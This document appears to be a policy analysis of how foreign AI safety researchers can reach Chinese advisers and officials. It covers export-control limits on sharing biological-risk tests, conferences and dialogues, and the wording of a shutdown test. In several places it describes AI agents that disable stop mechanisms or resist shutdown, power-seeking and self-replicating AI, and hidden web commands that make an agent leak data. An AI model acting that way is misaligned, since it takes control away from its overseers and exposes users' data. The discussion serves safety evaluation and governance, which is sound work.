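- In June 2026 they detained Min Zin, a political analyst and US citizen, in Yunnan province. The US government called this improper, while China said he was suspected of breaking the law.

The closest case in AI involved a Chinese executive. In March 2026, Chinese authorities reportedly barred the head of the AI company Manus from leaving the country over the company's sale to Meta, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information.

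A foreigner who gives a talk on AI agents seems unlikely to be detained, though the consequences of detention could be severe. The risk is probably higher for someone who also studies China's military or politics, or who collects confidential documents. Refused visas and cancelled invitations are probably more common than detentions but seldom become public.

Researchers can also face legal trouble at home. In January 2021, US prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with concealing links to China. They dropped the case a year later.

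### Sharing an unpublished test of dangerous abilities

A shutdown test is fairly easy to share because it doesn't teach anyone how to cause harm. Suppose instead that a team at an American university wrote 200 questions to test whether a model can help someone fix mistakes while growing a dangerous virus, and virologists wrote the answer key. Shanghai AI Laboratory might want this test, because the lab could not rule out worrying biological abilities in most of the models it examined in 2025.

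The legal risk depends partly on what the team plans to publish. If it intends to publish everything, the test may count as fundamental research, and the team could probably share it early without a licence. But a careful team would keep the answer key secret, which would put the key outside the fundamental-research exemption. Some information about dangerous pathogens needs a licence for China whoever receives it, so the university's export-control office would have to check the key before the team sent it to Shanghai. The team would need a licence to send the key to BAAI in any case, and the US government would probably refuse one.

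Publishing everything would remove most of the export-control problem but make the security problem much worse. Anyone could read the answers, including people who want to grow the virus. The questions would also end up in the training data of new models, which would then score well without having the ability the questions are meant to test.

Private sharing limits the number of readers, but the team would lose control of the copies. The laboratory might store them badly, or Chinese authorities might demand to see them. Sharing also carries a reputational risk. A newspaper could report that an American university had given a Chinese laboratory questions about biological weapons, and having an export licence would do little to calm the reaction.

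| Option | Legal risk | Security risk | Reputational cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the full test to BAAI | High | High | High |
| Send the full test to Shanghai AI Laboratory | Medium, depending on the answer key | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Publish the full test | Low under export controls | Very high | Medium, since critics may call it reckless |
| Publish the method, code and harmless sample questions | Low | Low | Low |

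A hacking test raises another problem if it contains unfixed software flaws. Chinese rules from 2021 require the maker of an affected product to report a flaw to MIIT within two days. They also forbid people to share information about undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. A test built from flaws that companies have already fixed avoids this problem.

The last option in the table is the best for the virus test. The Shanghai laboratory could use the published method to write its own questions with Chinese virologists. Both teams could then test the same open models and compare the total scores. If the two tests ranked the models in a similar order, each team would have some evidence that its own test worked, without seeing the other's answers.

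## Making first contact through conferences, expert dialogues and intermediaries

A foreign researcher can lawfully discuss published work with almost anyone in China, but getting the first conversation is harder. The professors and laboratory directors who advise the Chinese government presumably get many emails from strangers and are more likely to answer someone they have met at a conference or through a colleague.

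Some of these meetings are open to anyone with a ticket, while others are by invitation only. The official talks between the US and Chinese governments are the hardest to get into, and it is unclear whether the latest round took place.

### The World AI Conference

Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference (WAIC) every July. It is probably the best place to meet several Chinese advisers on one trip, because Tsinghua's policy institutes, Shanghai AI Laboratory and foreign think tanks hold events around that week.

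The 2025 conference ran from 26 to 28 July, with over 100 smaller forums besides the main sessions. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15 in 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton gave keynote speeches at the main forum, where Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, called for regular dialogues on specific topics. Xue Lan and the heads of CAICT and CCID spoke at a separate session on safety. A full recording of that session is online, so the main reason to travel to Shanghai is to talk with people afterwards.

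In 2026 Xi Jinping gave a keynote, and Concordia AI held a Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. Xue, Zhou Bowen and the UN's envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, took part in the forum, which covered subjects including open-weight models, self-improving AI and global governance.

Another session that week dealt with cooperation on artificial general intelligence. Speakers argued that countries could manage shared risks without adopting the same laws, if they agreed on a common vocabulary and recognised one another's tests. They cited a 1972 agreement that helped the US and Soviet navies avoid incidents at sea. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, writing in a collection with colleagues, thought their proposal was the clearest practical one of the week. A researcher with a new test would have had an obvious reason to talk to the speakers.

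The closed workshops around the conference offer longer conversations. In 2025 six organisations held one on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI and Tsinghua's CISS and I-AIIG are based in China, and the other three were the Carnegie Endowment and two groups at Oxford. A foreign researcher who knew nobody in Beijing could have asked Carnegie or the Oxford groups for an invitation. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

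A few visitors meet senior officials. Before the 2025 conference, Hinton, Andrew Yao and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts of the meetings don't specify which risks they discussed. Other researchers should expect to meet professors and their staff, and should write to them well before July.

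### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are much smaller. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, convened the first one in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series. Each of the first four meetings ended with a joint statement.

| Meeting | What the signatories called for | Contact with policymakers |
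|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks | Took place just before Britain's AI summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself unaided, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day |
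| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and more money for safety and verification research | Presented the statement to a group of policymakers |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety guarantees from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design | Met senior Chinese officials and executives afterwards |

The statements have become more urgent. According to Concordia AI, the earlier ones mostly described future risks, while in Shanghai the signatories wrote that some current systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Shanghai statement, so a researcher who shows one of them a shutdown test for AI agents doesn't have to explain first why it is needed.

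Many of the same people return to these dialogues. At least eight of the 13 Chinese signatories in Beijing signed again in Venice six months later. Repeated meetings build trust, but returning participants leave few places for newcomers. The Beijing group included people from industry whom safety researchers seldom meet elsewhere, such as the head of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance.

IDAIS is invitation-only and most guests are senior, though a doctoral student at ETH Zurich signed the Oxford and Venice statements. A less well-known researcher could send the Safe AI Forum a two-page summary of a relevant result, or ask a past signatory to suggest them. Researchers who aren't invited can still use the published statements to find Chinese experts who have publicly endorsed a particular position.

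### Track two dialogues

At a track two dialogue, experts without official authority discuss a problem and report back informally to their governments. The best-known US-China series on AI, between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS, concentrates on national security.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years in a track two dialogue on AI to discuss the prospects for official talks and shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. The dialogue therefore dates to about 2019, well before the US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in 2024. The official talks then stopped for two years, during which a standing group of experts was one of the few ways to continue the conversation.

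Taking part is a large commitment for someone who only wants to present a single finding. Participants have to return for several meetings, and the organisers tend to need people who know about military or foreign policy. A technical researcher may do better to offer a short background paper on one question, such as how to tell whether an AI agent has escaped its developer's control. A useful paper may lead to an invitation.

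CISS's scholars also speak publicly about official negotiations. In September 2026, its research fellow Sun Chenghao explained how the US and Chinese governments could warn each other about AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports his view that both countries would only need to acknowledge that they are vulnerable, not trust each other. He wanted designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. It's unclear whether his advice reached the negotiators, but he is clearly someone to approach with a proposal on AI incidents.

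Brookings also holds public events, which take very little time to attend. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered one in October, and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced an online discussion for 23 November. Asking a good question at an online event is a modest start, but it gives the researcher a reason to write to the speaker afterwards.

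### The International AI Safety Report

Researchers can also get to know Chinese experts by writing with them. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. China nominated Zeng Yi. His membership is better evidence of official standing than most titles Chinese experts use abroad, because it required a government nomination, but it does not mean the government accepts the report's findings.

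Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers to the same edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. A foreign contributor would have worked on the same document as all four, though mostly from a distance and perhaps without speaking to any of them.

Most researchers won't become contributors, but they can send the writers a paper that fills a gap in the evidence. If the report cites the paper, Chinese readers will find it in a document that China's nominee helped review.

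### Which meeting to choose

The times below are rough estimates and include travel where it is necessary.

| Way to meet | Who can take part | Time | Chinese advisers likely to be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC's public forums | Ticket holders, though some sessions have their own rules | About a week | Xue, Zhou and leaders of CAICT, mostly on stage |
| Closed workshops during WAIC | Invited guests | Up to a day on the same trip | Scholars from CISS and I-AIIG |
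| IDAIS | Invited guests, mostly senior scientists | Up to a week | Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and often Zeng |
| Track two dialogues | Invited guests who can keep attending | Several meetings over some years | CISS scholars and retired officials |
| International AI Safety Report | Writers and reviewers whom the organisers choose | Weeks or months, mostly at home | Zeng, Yao and Zhang, mostly at a distance |
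| Public online events | Anyone who registers | An hour or two | Depends on the event |

For the shutdown test, WAIC is the best choice. The researcher could publish the test in the spring, try to join a workshop, and ask for two or three meetings in Shanghai with people who run evaluations rather than with more famous speakers. IDAIS would suit a proposal for an international red line better, and a track two dialogue would suit a plan for handling an incident.

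### Concordia AI

Many foreign researchers will first hear about these meetings from Concordia AI. It organises events, introduces Chinese and foreign experts to each other and explains each side's work to the other. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai.

Concordia AI produces several things that a newcomer can use before contacting anyone:

- Its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, published four briefs in September and October 2026, on subjects such as TC260's new framework, China's export controls on AI and a new safety department at ByteDance.
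- Its yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*, gives a longer view. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive website.
- Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests leading models and tracks how their risks change. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated.
- Its WAIC forum brings advisers and foreign scientists together, and the newsletter invited readers to the 2026 one.

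Concordia AI's platform may be the best reason for a technical researcher to get in touch. The organisation launched version 2.0 at WAIC on 19 July and reported in August that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. It had found no progress in one area, which a test of whether agents accept shutdown would help measure. Concordia AI's staff could run the test without waiting for a standards committee, and the results might then interest Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI.

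The funding for this work is harder to establish. Concordia AI is a social enterprise, which could mean that it relies on grants, client fees or both. A researcher whose employer has rules about Chinese partners should ask about its main sources of funding and whether any AI developer or government body pays for the specific project.

Concordia AI presents the monitoring platform as an independent evaluation of models, but it also works with some of the organisations it writes about. It has written a framework with the developer Z.AI, collected safety practices with CAICT and joined TC260's WG9. Those relationships make it useful as an intermediary, but they could also make its staff reluctant to criticise a partner. Like any organisation in Beijing, it also has to consider how the authorities will react to what it publishes. None of this shows that its work is biased.

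A bigger concern is how many foreigners depend on Concordia AI. If ten foreign groups asked it to pass on proposals in the month before WAIC, its staff would have to choose, and they would reasonably prefer the ideas that fit their own priorities. Chinese advisers would then see only some of the foreign safety research, without knowing what was missing. If the authorities restricted Concordia AI's foreign contacts, all ten groups would lose their introduction at once.

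Information about Chinese policy can also depend too heavily on one source. Several English-language analyses can agree because their writers read the same newsletter. Reading ChinAI, DigiChina, Geopolitechs, SESEC and Trivium China offers some protection, as does reading the Chinese original of any document that matters to a decision. A sensible researcher would accept an introduction from Concordia AI, then build a direct relationship with the person they meet.

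### The official US-China dialogue

The United States and China first held government talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The United States brought technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The talks made little progress, and two years passed without another round.

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The first discussion was in New York in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported it as part of the consultations on trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy, led the two sides.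 Afterwards, Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

Trump and Xi formalized the arrangement in Washington later that week. The White House calls it a "super intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet "by November", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put the next round in November.

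There is no public sign that a separate November round took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said to ask the department responsible, according to Beijing Daily. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

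Xi and Trump met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, but it doesn't mention a meeting of the dialogue. Five days later, a caption in Caixin still described the next round as due in November.

Officials may have met quietly, postponed the round or decided that the Shenzhen summit was enough. The American wording is loose enough to allow the last possibility. Without a public record of a meeting, nobody outside the governments can say who attended. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which may clarify what happened.

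Public statements about the incident channel also leave unclear who would staff it and what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

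### Whether outside experts can contribute

Outside experts have no known formal way to submit evidence to the US-China AI dialogue, but they have some indirect ones. Before publishing *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on the likely November agenda, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian spoke to a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator, several organisations that work between the two countries and a central participant in track two talks. The article also quotes someone close to the Chinese negotiators, who said the specific questions had been postponed from September to November for lack of time.

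The first of those questions was which events count as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The two sides would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. Technical researchers are well suited to help answer these questions. For example, someone with a shutdown test could propose a severity scale that ranks an agent that ignores a stop command in a laboratory well below one that disables the stop mechanism on a company's live system.

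The researcher could send the scale to Sun at CISS and to officials at home. A short version in Chinese would help. The researcher could also write an article for the Chinese press. In the Caixin piece of 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already said that he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, so the article was timely, whether or not any negotiator read it.

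Experts might get a more direct role if the governments changed who is on their delegations. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends pairing senior officials with technical experts. It would limit the talks to shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, and leave out export controls. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gives a reason for a narrow agenda, writing that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed over unrelated issues.

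Export controls would be hard to keep out, however, because the officials who led the September meeting also negotiate on trade. A technical expert who joined either delegation might spend much of the day listening to a dispute about chips.

Researchers from other countries have even less access to a bilateral negotiation. They can approach their own governments, some of which talk to China about AI directly, as Britain's does.

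### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At WAIC in 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's new body for AI diplomacy. Details were still sparse that autumn, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. WAICO's 29 founding members include no major Western democracy.

WAICO's early agenda is mostly about helping developing countries use AI. Xi announced 5,000 training places for people from those countries over five years, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa. These offers could suit a researcher in Indonesia or Brazil, both founding members, but they aren't much use to a safety researcher in Canada or Germany.

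It isn't clear what WAICO will offer experts from countries that haven't joined. Graylin recommends that the governments of those countries seek observer status and take part in technical work on evaluation standards, but WAICO hasn't necessarily agreed to either. He also advises watching for WAICO's first work programme and for a request from any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to become an observer. Until something like that happens, sending WAICO a safety test is unlikely to achieve much.

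The UN is easier to approach. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, attracted more than 1,500 submissions. Most of the non-governmental groups put safety first, while governments prioritized helping countries build their own AI capacity. A submission is easy to make, but it competes with many others and may never reach a Chinese adviser.

### How first contacts go wrong

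A researcher who spends a week in Shanghai with only Yao, Zeng and the staff of Concordia AI could overestimate how much China's AI industry worries about losing control of AI. Graylin, who spoke to developers and people close to the regulators during one week in 2026, got the impression that developers generally treated safety as a legal obligation and that many already found the rules burdensome. For the regulators, safety mainly meant control of information. Some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control, but the laboratories mostly weren't.

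It therefore makes sense to arrange at least one meeting with somebody who has no particular interest in extreme risks. For the shutdown test, that could be an engineer who builds agents, or someone at China Mobile who decides whether a proposed requirement is affordable. They may argue, as several developers did to Graylin, that American chip restrictions leave them with too little computing power for thorough testing. It's better to hear that objection first in a private meeting than in the comments on a draft standard.

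A single visit also rarely achieves much. After Geneva, the two governments had no second meeting to sort out their different expectations. Individual researchers can follow up fairly easily. Within a couple of weeks of returning home, they can send a Chinese translation of the test or the results for a new Chinese model, then suggest a call in the autumn. Someone who can afford only one trip should probably wait until they have something to follow up with.

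Joint statements can also be mistaken for government commitments. Chinese officials reportedly responded with enthusiasm when the IDAIS scientists presented their red lines in Beijing in 2024, but that didn't commit any ministry to anything. WAIC's 2025 action plan included shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, but the organisers issued it in the conference's name, and Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying it out.

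After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Xinhua's report on the meeting, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, with no mention of the military. A researcher who plans to cite the agreement in Beijing should look for a Chinese text that confirms it.

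## Wording a proposal and checking whether it had an effect

A contact in China is more likely to pass on a researcher's proposal if officials will recognise the problem it addresses. The hardest choice in wording the proposal is whether to mention loss of control over AI. Two observers of the 2026 World AI Conference had different impressions of how well that subject is received in China.

### Two impressions of the same conference

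Alvin Graylin thought proposals about loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction" with regulators who mainly worried about controlling information. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, he suggests proposing joint work against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the 2025 conference. He called Xi Jinping's remarks on safety groundbreaking and thought *anquan* was starting to cover loss of control as well as social stability. A leading safety researcher joked to colleagues in Shanghai that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

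Triolo and Graylin seem to have relied on different people. Triolo wrote mostly about institutions that work on safety, while Graylin drew on developers and people close to the regulators. Graylin also noticed growing interest in loss of control at some safety institutions, so the two disagree mainly about how far the concern has spread.

Official statements from 2026 support Triolo. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi told the conference that "we must" keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Two months earlier, the CAC had issued joint guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines also say that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions.

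Xi's phrase "loss of control" is ambiguous, however. Sheehan (2026) warns in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that it can also refer to industrial systems going wrong. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS doubts that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about misaligned AI. She sees one sign that Xi might share it, which is that he distinguishes "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, from "secondary" ones.

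China's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, support Graylin's view. Concordia AI found that they dealt with current harms and not with frontier risks. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described Chinese experts and industry as still mostly concerned with practical matters such as chip restrictions, model registration and content rules.

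Chinese experts are at least willing to discuss loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) report presenting on it in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 and finding a basis for structured dialogue. But they went to China to argue for such dialogue, and agreeing to discuss a risk is much easier than writing a rule about it.

Graylin's alternative also has difficulties. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Mythos as China's top grievance before the official talks. An American who proposes joint cyber defence may therefore first have to respond to complaints about American models. Biological tests are also hard to share legally.

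### Wording the shutdown test

Both men's evidence suggests that a proposal for a shutdown test should describe it in terms of agents. The researcher could write, "This test measures whether a user can stop an AI agent in the middle of a task, even if the agent could finish it by disabling the stop mechanism." If the proposal instead began, "This test detects early signs that AI may escape human control and threaten humanity," an official could easily dismiss it as speculation about superintelligence.

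The second version describes the same experiment and fits the CAC's concern with operational loss of control. In Chinese, the researcher could use *kezhongduanxing* (可中断性, "interruptibility"), which appears in TC260's 2026 framework and is much more precise than *anquan*.

The emphasis can change with the reader. An engineer at China Mobile will want to know how long the test takes and what it costs. In a letter to Andrew Yao or Xue Lan, the researcher can say plainly why the test matters. There is no need to hide that reason from the engineer, who can look up the researcher's other papers, but one sentence about it near the end of the proposal is enough.

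Sheehan notes that Chinese officials and scholars gain an advantage in regulatory fights and grant applications if they can tie their work to Xi's words. A Chinese co-author will know whether quoting Xi would help, so a foreigner should probably leave that decision to them.

It also helps if a proposal doesn't sound like a lecture from abroad. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks a basic federal framework. Reporting failures by American and Chinese models side by side makes that reaction less likely.

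### Whether adapting to anquan helps the censors

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, thinks foreigners are too quick to assume that Chinese officials share their idea of AI safety. His main example is a standard on generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025. It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to guard against 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". A body involved in the drafting also helped write sample questions, which treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

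Ten of the 17 companies that first signed CAICT's safety commitments had input into the standard. Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two offered only assurances that the government protects ethnic cultures. A foreigner who adopts the vocabulary of *anquan* to please officials could make this system look more respectable. Graylin acknowledges a similar objection, that cooperation "could legitimize content-governance norms the United States opposes".

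Graylin replies that the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences. He thinks an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the present situation and makes each country better able to check what the other is doing. Colville himself thinks scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

This reply works well for a shutdown test, which is of little use to a censor, but badly for a filter that blocks dangerous answers, because a developer could train the same filter to block questions about Taiwan. A researcher can reduce the problem by stating which behaviour is being tested, declining to write questions for a general bank of safety questions, and not praising China's "AI safety system" in a joint statement.

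### How to trace an idea

Suppose that a year later a Chinese standard requires agents to stop on command. The researcher will be tempted to take some credit. A sensible starting assumption is that the proposal had no effect, since Geopolitechs observes that much of China's own academic debate on AI governance seems to have had limited influence on policy. The following checks can then show whether there is reason to think otherwise:

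1. Find the earliest dated version of the idea abroad and in China. Search in Chinese, because translations can omit important words. Sheehan points out that TC260's 2025 framework had a Chinese term for "secondary" risks that the official English version left out.
2. Compare distinctive wording, such as an unusual category, a threshold or a list in the same order. General phrases like "human oversight" prove very little.
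3. Look for citations in both directions. China Daily reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report highlighted TC260's 2025 framework, so an idea in a foreign report may have come from China.
4. Look for shared authors and meetings. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *Singapore Consensus 2026*, list Xue, Yao and Zhou Bowen on the same steering committee as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Zhou also chairs WG9, so he could carry an idea from one to the other.
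5. List the domestic causes, and ask whether the Chinese text would probably look the same without the foreign idea.

The researcher can make the proposal's influence easier to trace by publishing a dated version before sending it to anyone and by including one or two unusual details in the test. For example, the test might count the actions an agent takes after a stop command and sort the results into four named categories. If a Chinese standard later used those categories, coincidence would be unlikely.

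Each link can then be graded as documented, plausible or unsupported. It is documented if a citation, copied wording or a drafter's account shows the connection. It is plausible if the dates fit and known people, meetings or institutions connect the two ends, but nobody has shown that the idea passed between them. It is unsupported if the only evidence is good timing or a general resemblance.

Timing is weak evidence of influence. Kelly and colleagues left Beijing in late April 2026 after presenting on loss of control, and the CAC's guidelines naming "operational loss of control" came out in May. But officials had probably been working on the guidelines for months, and TC260 had been writing about loss of control since 2024, so a claim that the trip influenced the guidelines would be unsupported.

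### From scientists' warnings to Xi's 2026 speech

China's leaders have said more about AI safety since 2024, and many people would like to know whether scientists' warnings influenced what they say.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Party's Central Committee | Called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan* |
| November 2024 | Xi, meeting President Biden | Agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons |
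| January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang | Asked for international rules so that AI doesn't become a "Pandora's Box" |
| April 2025 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | Called for systems to monitor risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies |
| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang, at WAIC | Said that humanity should always control AI |
| January 2026 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | Raised loss of control while discussing future technologies in general |
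| June 2026 | Li, in Dalian | Warned of humanity "losing control" if governments delay regulation |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi, to Chinese scientists | Called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi, at WAIC | Called for better measures to prevent loss of control |

MIRI collected several of these statements. The June quotation is less certain because it comes from OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in Xi's tone from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong". Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he pressed for self-reliance and practical applications as well as safety at the April 2025 session.

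The scientists' statements began in 2023. Zeng Yi signed two foreign open letters on AI risk that spring and told the UN Security Council in July that AI could cause human extinction. That month China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The first IDAIS meeting took place in October, so its participants can't claim to have introduced the idea of a stop button to Chinese diplomats.

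These warnings could plausibly have influenced the Party's July 2024 call. Foreign and Chinese scientists met senior officials in Beijing that March after agreeing on red lines for AI. According to Ng, official study materials on the July decision, co-edited by Xi, stress looking ahead and reducing risks as far as possible. That is close to what the scientists wanted, but the Party talks about other dangers in the same way, and the wording of its July call includes none of the scientists' distinctive terms.

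The next link, from the July 2024 call to Xi's Politburo remarks of April 2025, is also plausible, because the same leadership returned to the subject and the monitoring, warnings and emergency response he mentioned are reasonable ways to carry out the earlier decision. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, who briefed that session, hadn't spoken publicly about frontier safety before the summer. No public evidence connects his briefing to foreign scientists' warnings, so the claim that those warnings influenced the session is unsupported.

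The link between the April 2025 remarks and the WAIC speech is documented. The same speaker asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response both times.

Xi's newer phrases seem to come from TC260. Its 2025 framework included "preventing loss of control" among its principles, and Sheehan thinks the same document made the distinction between inherent and secondary risks prominent. Xi used both ten months later, though his speechwriters could have found them elsewhere, so this link is plausible but unproven. TC260 then copied a long passage from the speech into its 2026 framework almost word for word, which documents influence in the other direction.

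| Link | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' warnings to the July 2024 call | Plausible | Scientists met officials, but the wording isn't distinctive |
| July 2024 call to Xi's April 2025 remarks | Plausible | The same leadership gave more detail on a similar idea |
| Foreign warnings to Xi's April 2025 remarks | Unsupported | No known citation, shared wording or meeting |
| Xi's April 2025 remarks to his WAIC speech | Documented | The same speaker repeated the same measures |
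| TC260's 2025 framework to the WAIC speech | Plausible | Two distinctive phrases match |
| The WAIC speech to TC260's 2026 framework | Documented | TC260 copied the wording |

If the scientists influenced Xi's language, they may have done so through TC260. Their Beijing red lines of March 2024 covered AI that copies itself or seeks power. Six months later, TC260 warned in its first framework that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. The overlap is fairly distinctive and makes influence plausible. But the red lines didn't include self-awareness, which Chinese scientists had linked to loss of control as early as 2021, so at least part of the warning probably had a Chinese source.

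In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests another explanation for Xi's speech. When Chinese models lagged behind, leaders could treat their dangers as distant. Now that the models are close to the frontier, leaders have more reason to take the risks seriously and to show foreign customers and governments that they do. Xi could have given the speech for these reasons without any scientist's letter.

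### The OpenClaw warnings as a domestic cause

A more immediate domestic cause is OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* gives the sequence of official warnings:

- On 5 February MIIT's vulnerability database warned of relatively high security risks in some versions.
- In mid-March CNCERT warned about malicious plug-ins, misread instructions and web pages with hidden commands that make the agent leak data.
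- A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.
- TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

WG9 discussed the mandatory agent standard, with its emergency shutdown requirement, soon after these warnings. OpenClaw could easily explain why officials wanted rules for agents that spring, even if a foreigner had published a shutdown test in January. China was already drafting agent standards before OpenClaw, and 13 companies had signed safety commitments for agents in early February.

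According to Concordia AI's summary, the warnings dealt with attacks, software flaws and mistakes, and none concerned an agent that resists a stop command. If the final standard only limits permissions and requires an off switch, OpenClaw is enough to explain it. If it also requires testers to give the agent a chance to disable the switch, a connection with shutdown research is more plausible.

The OpenClaw episode is a weaker explanation for Xi's language, because he had already spoken of loss of control in January, before the first warning. It may still have made officials more receptive to the subject by July.

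### What counts as success, and how long it takes

A proposal can succeed at several levels. The times below are rough estimates from the publication of a finished test.

| Result | Evidence to look for | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A Chinese report names the test or paper | Six months to a year |
| Test in use | A Chinese institution publishes results from it | About a year |
| Clause in a standard | The final text includes a distinctive requirement | One to three years |
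| Enforcement | A company changes a product or fails an official test because of the clause | Two years or more |

CAICT's January 2026 report cited an American experiment on OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Stanford's CyBench hacking exercises within about a year of their release. Both cases involved well-known work, so obscure researchers may wait longer for their work to be cited or used.

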